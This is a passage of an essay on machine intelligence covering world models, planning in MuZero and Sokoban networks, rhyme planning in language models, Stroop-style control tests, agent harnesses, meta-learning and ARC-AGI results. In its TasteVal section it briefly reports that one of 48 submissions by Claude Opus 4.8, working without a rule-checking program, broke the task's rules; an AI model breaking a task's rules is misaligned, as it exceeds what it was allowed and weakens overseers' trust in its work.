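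The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more sceptical. Beckmann and Queloz list her among the critics who think that language models mostly combine heuristics. According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that we lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She recommends methods psychologists developed for babies and animals, and cites as a warning Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof, but he was watching for small movements that people made when he reached the right number, and he failed when nobody present knew the answer.

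Mitchell's warning applies well to the taxi network, whose directions looked like knowledge of the city until researchers added detours. It applies less well to the Othello network, because that network passed a similar test and also an intervention test that Clever Hans's questioners could not have run. The charge of "heuristics" is also vague. A few narrow rules will fail outside their range, but if the rules combine to give the right answer in every new situation, the critic needs to say what a model would add.

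The theorem about general agents showed only that a capable agent's choices encode a model. The Othello interventions show a network whose choices depend on stored information about its small world. They therefore give someone who thinks intelligence depends on internal processing evidence that the theorem could not. A behaviourist can still accept this result as an explanation of how the network behaves so well.

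### Building the model in

Engineers can train a world model deliberately instead of hoping that one will emerge. Zhu distinguishes systems that predict future observations, such as the next frame of a video, from those that predict a more compact internal description. A compact description can leave out unimportant details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

Each of the Dreamer programs, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues began to publish in 2019, learns to compress what it sees and to predict how the compressed version and the reward will change after each action. It then practises on its own predictions instead of in the real environment. DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes a long series of steps, without human examples. Dreamer 4, from 2025, sometimes collected diamonds after learning only from recordings of play.

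Yann LeCun's joint-embedding approach also predicts compact descriptions, but it learns mainly from video rather than by acting. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were new to it. Interactive video models generate images instead of compact descriptions. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore, and keeps the scene largely consistent for a few minutes.

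Neither approach has proved better overall. Explicit models have done best where a system has to control a body or a game character and real practice is slow or expensive. The most capable general systems are still language models, which have learned mainly from predicting text and from rewards for good answers. Zhu points out that text is full of events, actions and their consequences, so predicting it can teach a network about them without a separate model.

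The orbit experiments are a small but cleaner comparison. Building structure into a network helps most when its designers already know which structure is right. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity, after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into it. Liu's team needed to build in much less, but the restriction that led their network to represent forces also made its predictions less accurate.

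Training a network to predict the world doesn't guarantee a coherent model either. Vafa's orbit network was explicitly trained to predict what comes next and did so very well, but it didn't learn a coherent model. A video model could also produce convincing scenes from inconsistent information about what lies behind the camera, so it needs the same tests as the taxi network.

A system can also do without a complete internal model by looking things up. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes a trained network from the product built around it, which may add tools, searches and stored records. A language model that can open a street map doesn't need an accurate map of Manhattan in its connections, for the same reason that Brooks's robots didn't need a description of the room. The model still has to detect when it has lost track of its location, so that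 it can consult the map.

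## Can AI systems plan and redirect themselves when goals change?

To act on a world model, a system also needs a goal and a way to work out which action will achieve it, just as a driver with a map of Manhattan still needs a destination and a route. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, which is the opposite direction to their theorem.

Flexible control takes more than planning. A driver may plan a good route to a friend's new house but turn towards the old one out of habit, or keep to the planned route long after the traffic has stopped moving.

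### Holding a goal against a habit

Psychologists distinguish automatic from controlled behaviour. Automatic responses, such as turning towards a sudden noise, are fast and need no attention, but they adapt poorly to new situations. Controlled behaviour depends on a goal or rule that the person has in mind. In two classic tests, the automatic response conflicts with the controlled one.

In the Stroop task, people see colour words in coloured ink and name the ink colour. If the word GREEN is in red ink, the right answer is "red", but people slow down because their strong habit of reading makes "green" compete with it. *Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* explains that the conflicting ink doesn't slow people when the task is to read the word instead. In the Wisconsin card-sorting task, people sort cards by the colour, shape or number of the symbols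 on them, and the experimenter changes the rule from time to time.

Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, report that people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, learn the first sorting rule without much difficulty but can't adapt when the rule changes. They also struggle with the Stroop task, especially when the instructions change often.

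Miller and Cohen explain both results by competition between pathways in the brain. Different pathways favour different responses, and the one with the most support wins. The prefrontal cortex holds a pattern of activity that represents the current goal and adds support to the pathways that suit it. Suppose reading the word has a strength of 5 and naming the ink a strength of 3. If the goal adds 3 to naming the ink, naming the ink wins by 6 to 5. If the goal fades and adds only 1, reading the word wins by 5 to 4, and the person says "green".

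Their everyday example is crossing a road. In most countries pedestrians look left first, but in England they need to look right. A visitor who remembers she is in England will look right, but if she forgets, she will probably look left. After enough practice, looking right becomes a habit too, and she no longer needs to remind herself where she is.

Miller and Cohen's theory requires a goal to persist despite distraction but also to change when it should. They add that the theory can't rely on a hidden controller, since that controller would also need explaining. Ryle made a similar objection to the idea that every intelligent act needs an earlier intelligent act.

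We can turn the theory into a standard for machines. A system with flexible control should be able to:

- keep a goal in use despite distractions;
- suppress a habitual response that conflicts with the goal;
- switch when the rule or the goal changes;
- stop when a plan is failing, and try something else.

The last requirement comes from Miller and Cohen's account of unfamiliar situations, in which people try whatever worked in similar circumstances and try something else if that fails. An observer can test all four requirements without looking inside the system. The theory adds an explanation, which is that one stored goal affects many responses, so changing the goal changes them all.

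### Searching with a learned model

The clearest case of planning in a machine is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, did not give it the rules of the games. It learned three functions instead:

- The first turns the current board or screen into an internal state, a set of numbers.
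- The second takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward.
- The third takes an internal state and gives a first guess at which actions are promising, along with an estimate of how well the game will turn out.

The internal state only has to support good predictions of rewards, values and promising moves, and doesn't have to contain a picture of the board.

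Before each move, MuZero runs many simulations, which are imagined continuations of the game. It picks the first move of each simulation by giving every available move *a* a score and taking the highest:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + 1.25 × *p*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average value of the simulations that started with that move, *p*(*a*) is the network's first guess, *n*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and *N* is the number of simulations so far. (The multiplier 1.25 creeps up as the search goes on, but only to about 1.29 after 800 simulations.) The second half of the formula favours moves that look promising but have had little attention. Suppose that after nine simulations there are two moves to choose from:

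| Move | First guess | Simulations | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3/8 = 0.83 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3/3 = 0.93 |

So the tenth simulation starts with B. It uses the same kind of score to choose each later move in the imagined game, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined before. If the network values that position at 0.85, the average for B rises to (2 × 0.55 + 0.85)/3 = 0.65. The next scores are then 0.85 for A and 0.95 for B, so the search stays with B. If the network instead values the position at 0.10, the average for B drops to 0.40 and its score to 0.70, and the search returns to A. At the end MuZero favours the move it has tried most often, so the search can override the first guess, much as a held goal can override a habit.

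MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that knew the rules, at chess, Go and shogi. It also beat the best model-free program on 42 of 57 Atari video games. In Go, the trained program kept getting stronger as its search time increased to 100 times what it had during training. Extra search helped much less on the Atari games, where MuZero played well even when it followed its first guesses without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that training had built the benefits of search into those guesses. Daw and colleagues similarly suggested that people's brains use their models to train their habits.

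MuZero does less well on the third part of the standard. It can change its plan many times a second, but its design has no input for a new goal. It learned its first guesses and values for a single goal, such as winning at chess. If we wanted it to keep both queens on the board for as long as possible instead, those values would be of little use, and it would need more training.

### A planner that nobody designed

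Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in a network that had no built-in model or search. The network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible, so planning ahead helps. The network learned by model-free methods, but its design let it run three rounds of internal calculation before each move. Earlier work had found that such networks solve more puzzles when they have extra time, which looks like planning but might have another cause.

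Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes to read two facts about each square from the network's activity: the direction, if any, from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

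The routes also developed over time, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles the network began with an obvious route, then dropped it for a longer one that was not blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved with each extra round of calculation.

Finally, the researchers changed the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never step here" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction to the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer of the network they altered, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns. A similar change to a box's route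 worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it rests mostly on selected examples and on the finding that its routes improve while the agent stands still. Still, we would not expect a table of habits to produce that improvement. The result also shows that "model-free" can describe how a system learned without describing what it learned to do. The network even revised its plans when walls appeared or vanished in the middle of a puzzle, which had not happened in training, but its goal was always the same.

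### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before starting the line of verse that will end with it, although a language model writes piece by piece and could start the line without planning its ending. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) retell one example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

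The researchers found patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When they suppressed these and added the pattern for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green". They repeated this in 25 poems, adding the pattern for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. But they found patterns for planned words in only about half of the poems, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

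The change to the rest of the line matters because Hanna and Ameisen argue that a model plans only if its representation of a future word both causes that word and shapes the words before it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it doesn't need that representation to write the next word, "is".

One test of whether language models plan ahead used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family of open models, the smallest always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion connection strengths usually got "an" right. Removing the internal pattern for "accountant" made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening it fivefold made them better. When these models wrote couplets, they often had a rhyme ready in advance but seldom shaped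 the line to fit it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why a probe alone would mislead us here. In the largest models of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in the other models, which instead used the last word of the first line when they produced the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that a similar intervention at the line break works in the much smaller Gemma2 9B, so size isn't the only factor.

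All of these models are small or old by current standards, and a line of verse requires only a short plan. The experiments establish that a network can learn to work backwards from a goal by predicting text, but not how far ahead the newest models can plan without writing anything down.

### Agents that run experiments

Current language models do most of their long-range planning in writing. Each sentence of reasoning becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can write down a goal, consider an option, notice a problem and try something else. This is a kind of search, with the text as a record of what the model has tried. Unlike MuZero, the model has no fixed rule for how much to explore each option, and it can stop after the first. But a user can give it a new goal in a single sentence, without retraining it.

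*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this kind of planning on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. The coding agent was the same every time. Each attempt had 40 hours on one AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the researchers compared the model with the best human attempt on each.

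The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used the chip 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03 on the same scale. Models have also become better at predicting what an experiment will show, which this sort of planning depends on. Their accuracy is now about halfway between that of guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the best that random variation allows.

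Newer models also recover better from early mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 hours in 43% of its attempts, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 tended to keep adjusting the settings of the first approach that worked.

Fable 5.1 did worse at stopping when a plan failed. It often combined several training runs in one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time, and it rarely cancelled an experiment except to fix a bug. It also seldom repeated an experiment to measure how much the result varied by chance. The people who made the strongest attempts measured this at the start and ignored improvements too small to mean much.

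One variation suggests that the models can plan and redirect themselves more than they normally do. Jaffe and Sherburn required an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, to write at least 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before it could sit idle during an experiment. It began to write down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would abandon the experiment. Its efficiency was 1.38 times as high as before, but the confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no real gain.

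*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) provides less encouraging evidence about how models choose between plans. Six leading models read seven papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments and ranked them before seeing any results. Other models, acting as auditors, judged 194 of the proposals sound, valuable and new. The six models' first choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than taking whichever experiment the model had written down first. If a model's ranking adds nothing to the order in which it proposed the experiments, it has produced alternatives without really comparing them.

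The two studies' results are consistent if models redirect themselves well mainly when they get quick, clear feedback. In TasteVal, models get a score after each experiment, whereas in rTaste they have to give a ranking before there are any scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of their problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though a drop of that size on four problems could be chance. TasteVal also keeps the goal fixed, so it measures how well a model changes its strategy, not whether it can switch goals.

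### When the familiar answer is wrong

Altered puzzles test whether a model can suppress a habit. In a well-known puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. The wolf can't be left alone with the goat, or the goat with the cabbage. The solution takes seven crossings. If the boat is changed to have room for all three, one crossing is enough, and somebody who had never heard the original would see this at once. If a solver still recites the seven crossings, the cause is a failure to suppress the familiar answer, not the difficulty of the new puzzle.

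The Stroop task sets up the same conflict in miniature. *CogBattery* (2026) gave a text version to many language models and compared them with people:

| | Correct when word and colour agree | Correct when they conflict | Gives the word instead when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.6% | 92.5% | 4.2% |
| Language models | 92.6% | 55.5% | 37.6% |

*Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models that process pictures also do worse when word and colour conflict, so the text format isn't the whole explanation.

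A critic can take these errors as evidence that the models lack control, because they follow the strongest association and their instructions fail to override it. Beckmann and Queloz's example of a working logic mechanism that is overridden when an argument sounds absurd also supports this reading.

But people make these errors too, and nobody concludes that people have no control. In *Facilitating Goal-Oriented Behaviour in the Stroop Task*, Parris, Bate and colleagues (2012) attribute part of the Stroop effect to a failure to hold on to the goal. When they showed people words related to the goal of answering quickly, such as "fast" and "hurry", people named the colours of mismatched colour words faster, though they made no fewer errors. On this reading, a model that recites the wrong solution to a river-crossing puzzle has lost hold of its goal, like a visitor to England who looks left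 out of habit before crossing the road.

The comparison with human lapses is imperfect, because the visitor has forgotten a fact, while a model's instructions are still in its input when it answers. In *CogBattery*, models recalled 13.5 words from a list of 16 on the first attempt, and people recalled only 7.2. So when a model gives the word instead of the colour, it probably still has the goal, but the tendency to give the word overrides it.

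Model size makes a large difference, however. Across all the models, conflict lowered accuracy by about 32 percentage points more than it did in people. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the excess was about 9 points, and it appeared in only four of them. In another test, which requires withholding a response to certain signals, none of those nine responded when it shouldn't have, while people did so 21% of the time. The text version removes the time pressure that makes this test hard for people, so the result doesn't show that the models have better control. Still, it is hard to argue from these results that language models in general lack control, because although the small ones often do, the larger ones' errors look more like lapses.

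A follow-up question could help distinguish the two readings in a particular case. If a reminder such as "check how many the boat holds" corrects the answer, the system had the ability to do the task but failed to apply it. If it keeps reciting seven crossings, it resembles the patients who went on sorting cards by the old rule.

### Does the surrounding software count?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that surrounds it. The harness writes the model's prompts, runs its tools, stores information between steps and continues the cycle of reasoning and acting. Some of an agent's control may therefore come from code that engineers wrote.

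Miller and Cohen's theory gives a reason to count the harness as part of the system. The prefrontal cortex holds the goal and is separate from many of the pathways it influences, but we still consider it part of the brain's own control system. A harness that stores the goal and gives it to the model before every step does much the same job.

On the other hand, a harness might contain the rule "after three failed tests, start again". The agent would then abandon a failing plan, but only because a programmer had decided in advance what counted as failure. Flexible control is supposed to work even in situations the programmer didn't foresee, where a rule like this may fail.

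Researchers can test whether control comes from the model or from the software around it by removing the software. In TasteVal, a program checked every proposed experiment against the rules of the task, so the main results don't show whether the models would have kept to the rules unaided. But Jaffe and Sherburn also let Claude Opus 4.8 do the whole job, including the coding, without that check. Only one of its 48 final submissions broke the rules, and its efficiency was almost the same, 0.80 compared with 0.84. Opus 4.8 therefore needed little help to keep to its task. The program that made Opus 5.0 write more had a different role, which was to give the model a reason to think while it waited. The model still came up with the predictions and stopping conditions itself.

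Both sides of the larger dispute have to say where the system ends. On the input-output view, the model and the model with its harness have different mappings, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra showed, so one may be intelligent where the other isn't. Someone who thinks the internal process matters has to decide what is internal. It makes more sense to ask what a component does, and whether it still works when the goal is new, than to exclude it arbitrarily because it is written in ordinary code or sits on another computer. We give people credit for self-control when they write their own reminders, and less when an assistant follows them around with a list. An agent that writes its own task list, and rewrites it when the user changes the goal, deserves the same credit as someone who writes their own reminders.

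## Is learning to learn more than a larger mapping?

An agent that changes its plan when its goal changes may be using only skills it already has. Learning to learn means getting better at picking up new skills. The psychologist Harry Harlow gave the classic demonstration in *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949).

Harlow showed a rhesus monkey two different objects, say a funnel and a soap dish, one of which always had food under it. He swapped their positions irregularly, so the monkey had to go by the object rather than its position. After six or more trials he brought out a new pair, and the monkey had to start again. His eight monkeys worked through 344 of these problems.

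On the first trial with a new pair, a monkey can only guess. The guess reveals the answer whether it is right or wrong, so a monkey that has learned how the problems work should make no mistakes from the second trial onwards, as IntroPsych's *Laws of Learning* explains for a version with doors. In the early problems, Harlow's monkeys did little better than chance on the second trial and needed many more trials to master each pair. By the last 56 problems, they were right on the second trial about 97% of the time.

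Thorndike's law of effect can't easily explain this. Under that law, a monkey would learn to connect reaching for the funnel with food, but that connection doesn't help when it next sees a thimble and a matchbox. The monkeys seem to have learned a rule that applies to any pair: stay with an object that had food under it, and otherwise switch. They improved partly by giving up other tendencies, such as trying the second object even after finding food under the first.

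Learning a single problem and learning to learn also develop at different ages. Harlow, Harlow and colleagues (1960), in *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response*, compared monkeys between 60 and 360 days old. The ability to learn a first pair of objects stopped improving at about 150 days. At every age tested, the monkeys were worse than adults at learning to learn, and the youngest could hardly do it at all.

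### Learning with fixed connections

A neural network can learn even while its weights, the strengths of its connections, stay fixed, if its activity carries information from one step to the next. Yan Duan and colleagues (2016) trained such networks in *RL²*. At each step, the network's input included its last action and the reward that followed. The network kept its activity throughout each problem and reset it before the next. On problems such as choosing between slot machines with unknown odds, the trained networks did about as well as methods that mathematicians had designed for them. Researchers call this approach meta-reinforcement learning.

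The simplest case is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Suppose that one lever pays on 75% of pulls and the other on 25%, and that the better lever is equally likely to be on the left or the right in each new game. A network could play this perfectly with a single number, *x*, as its activity. It starts each game at 0, and after each pull the fixed weights produce

new *x* = old *x* + *a* × *r*,

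where *a* is 1 for the left lever and −1 for the right, and *r* is 1 if the lever pays and −1 if it doesn't. The network pulls the left lever when *x* is positive and the right when it is negative, and chooses at random when it is 0. Because 75% is three times 25%, each increase of 1 in *x* triples the odds that the left lever is better. One game might begin like this:

| Pull | Lever | Result | Activity afterwards | Chance that left is better |
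|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left (at random) | Nothing | −1 | 25% |
| 2 | Right | Pays | −2 | 10% |
| 3 | Right | Nothing | −1 | 25% |
| 4 | Right | Pays | −2 | 10% |

The weights are the same after the fourth pull as before the first. Everything the network has learned about this game is in *x*, which is now −2. If an experimenter reset *x* to 0 after every pull, the network would always choose at random. If she changed *x* to 2, the network would switch to the left lever.

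Real networks of this kind have many units, and nobody writes the rule for them. Training adjusts the weights slowly over thousands of games until the units' activity can do the fast learning within each game. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues suggested that the brain works in a similar way, with dopamine slowly training the prefrontal cortex. They trained a network on a version of Harlow's task that used pictures, then froze its weights. The network could still learn from a single trial with pictures it had never seen. A similar network also produced the model-based pattern of choices in the two-step task, although its training was model-free.

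Language models can learn within a prompt in much the same way. Suppose a prompt reads "lemon = dax, honey = wif, vinegar = dax, sugar =". A capable model will continue with "wif", and if another prompt swaps the two invented words, it will answer "dax". The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the text and the activity it produces. But some sets of examples teach the model nothing new. A list of English words with their French translations, for instance, may only show the model which of its existing skills to use.

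### Does the mapping already contain the learning?

While these networks learn within a task, they follow a fixed rule that maps histories to actions. Yamin and colleagues divide such a rule, called a policy, into two functions that don't change as the agent learns. One turns the history into a memory, and the other turns the memory and the goal into probabilities for the next action.

A defender of the input-output view can therefore treat Harlow's monkeys like the player who learned to guess two heads. The mapping already assigns slow improvement on a new pair to histories with few earlier pairs, and success on the second trial to histories with hundreds. Even a system whose weights change fits this description if its history includes its training, because the training program is a fixed rule for changing the weights. Any random choices the program makes can appear in the mapping as probabilities.

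A critic can reply that the mapping leaves the success unexplained, and that only a compact procedure explains success on tasks that nobody listed. Each pull of the bandit has two possible levers and two possible results, so after ten pulls there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories. A table would need an entry for each, whereas the network needs only 11 values of *x*, the even numbers from −10 to 10. Similarly, in Harlow's task, a monkey that had learned to stay with the rewarded object could handle a new pair of objects, which a memorised list of pairs would not cover.

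This is a convincing explanation of how real animals and networks learn. It is a weaker argument against behaviourism about intelligence, because Block's programmers list everything. Their robot would have entries for every toy anyone could ever buy, so there would be no unlisted tasks for it to fail.

The critic might answer that the table doesn't learn, since its entries never change. But the weights of the bandit network never change either, and it would be odd to deny that the network learns which lever is better. The network's activity does change, and so does the table's current place in the list.

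A better reason for treating the network and the table differently is how they handle equivalent histories. A win on the left and a loss on the right are equally good evidence for the left lever, and in the network both raise *x* by 1. In the table they lead to separate entries, which give the same lever only because whoever filled in the table made them agree. A functionalist can therefore object, as with McDermott's optimised program, that nothing in the table combines the separate pieces, and a behaviourist can again reject the objection.

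### Measuring learning instead of skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a high score on a fixed task may reveal little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or practice. A chess program may beat everyone and be unable to learn draughts. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills. Without its weights and averages, his formula for a system that reaches a given level of skill at one task is

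efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that goes beyond the simplest rule that fits the practice examples. Prior knowledge is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and experience is how much relevant information it took in while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, both starting with prior knowledge of 0.2. If one needs 0.4 units of experience and the other needs 1.0, their efficiencies are 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1 and 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. The full measure averages such results over a range of tasks.

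This is still largely a behavioural measure, because an examiner can give both systems the same task and count the examples or moves each needs to master it. Legg and Hutter's score also favours fast learners, but it does not penalise an agent that starts with the answers.

The term for prior knowledge does depend on what is inside a system, but Chollet measures that knowledge by the length of the shortest program that could produce it, regardless of how the system stores it. A huge table of answers that a short procedure could generate contains hardly more information than the procedure, so his formula would not penalise Block's machine for its size.

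### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's paper introduced a test now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, such as making each shape fall until it lands on something. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid. The puzzles use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that people and machines need little prior knowledge. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde calls this a test of "metalearning", or learning to learn, because each puzzle has a different rule but the rules share some concepts.

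ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests.

| Test | An early score | Best score for a general AI model by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
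| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.26% (leading models, March 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

The latest scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*. On the first test, models took four years to get from 0% to 5%, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The 75.7% run cost $2,680 for 100 puzzles, or about $27 each, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

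*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry for ARC-AGI-2 cost only 20 cents a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%. These results weaken one argument by Eponon and colleagues, who took large neural networks' persistent difficulty with ARC puzzles as evidence of a flaw in the networks' basic design.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Chollet's formula than the earlier tests because it counts the actions an agent takes, which measures how much experience of a game the agent needs. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that a score of 100% means completing every level in no more actions than the human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions taken by those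 who finished the level.

The 100% human score that ARC Prize (2026) gave when it launched the test doesn't describe a typical person. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A person loses points for unfinished levels as well as for extra moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to score close to 100% on the benchmark. It needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Its notes reduced each game to a few symbols for positions, rules and planned moves. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote one program to predict the movements of guards in a maze and another to check predictions against what happened. This looks like a compact procedure for a task that nobody had listed in advance.

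Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write during a game, and 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved. Both runs used the same weights, so the gap shows how much of the learning was in the retained text and activity. The run that preserved its reasoning also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar gap. Faisal reports that it scored 70.3% in the standard set-up, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

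Software around a model can also supply prior knowledge. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what they have seen and plan with it. Older models scored about 99% on the public games this way, though the harness reran the games they did badly on with a stronger model and kept the better result. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects software custom-made for the test but accepts general settings available to every customer. His distinction fits his formula, since a harness designed for these games contains some of its designers' knowledge of them.

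The tests control a model's earlier experience much less well. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar ones. This is fair if the question is whether the model has learned to learn, because Harlow's monkeys also practised on hundreds of similar problems. But a high score then shows efficient learning within a new game after an unknown amount of preparation, and Chollet's formula also takes that preparation into account.

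Smaller systems offer cleaner comparisons. Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, and it solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their system searches for the short program that best accounts for the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 each, although its designers supplied the pattern-matchers that guide the search.

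ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Keeping what has been learned

Critics also object that current models don't keep what they learn after release. A model may work out a game's rules during one conversation, but it normally starts the next without them, unless the software around it has saved a record. Developers can't simply leave the training program running, because networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Eponon and colleagues cite James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who traced this "catastrophic forgetting" to old and new tasks sharing the same connections. Kirkpatrick's team reduced it by making the connections that mattered most for earlier tasks harder to change.

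Researchers in continual learning try to let a system keep learning without this loss. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues gave a language model a large set of memory slots and updated only those most specific to the new facts. Performance on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they taught the model the same facts by adjusting all its weights. Another approach leaves the weights unchanged. In a paper that won first place in the 2026 ARC Prize, Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code.

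Forgetting between conversations is a serious limitation, but it doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on an intelligence test. The input-output view can also easily account for the limitation, since a model that starts afresh with each conversation has a different mapping from one that keeps improving.

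Saved notes can make up for some of this. One sentence, "stay with the object that had food under it", would preserve most of what Harlow's monkeys learned in 344 problems. Notes are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognising a forged signature. Searching a long record can also take so much time that the system never gets faster.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure this kind of improvement, because in its standard set-up a model's notes last for only one game. To measure it with Harlow's design, an experimenter could give a deployed system hundreds of related games in a row, let it keep whatever it saved, and compare how many actions it needed in the first few games and in the last few.

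## What does self-monitoring add, and do AI systems have it?

An agent that keeps notes from one game to the next has to judge which of its methods worked, and that takes self-monitoring. The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens gave the standard account of this ability in *Metamemory* (1990), which divides thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, such as learning a list of French words. The meta level holds a simplified model of how the task is going. It receives information from the object level, which Nelson and Narens called monitoring, and sends back instructions, which they called control.

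A student might judge that she has learned *chien* but not *écureuil*, and spend her last ten minutes on *écureuil*. During the test, she may keep searching for the word because she feels it is on the tip of her tongue. Monitoring and control can fail separately. She may think she knows a word only because it looks familiar, or she may know that she hasn't learned it and stop studying anyway.

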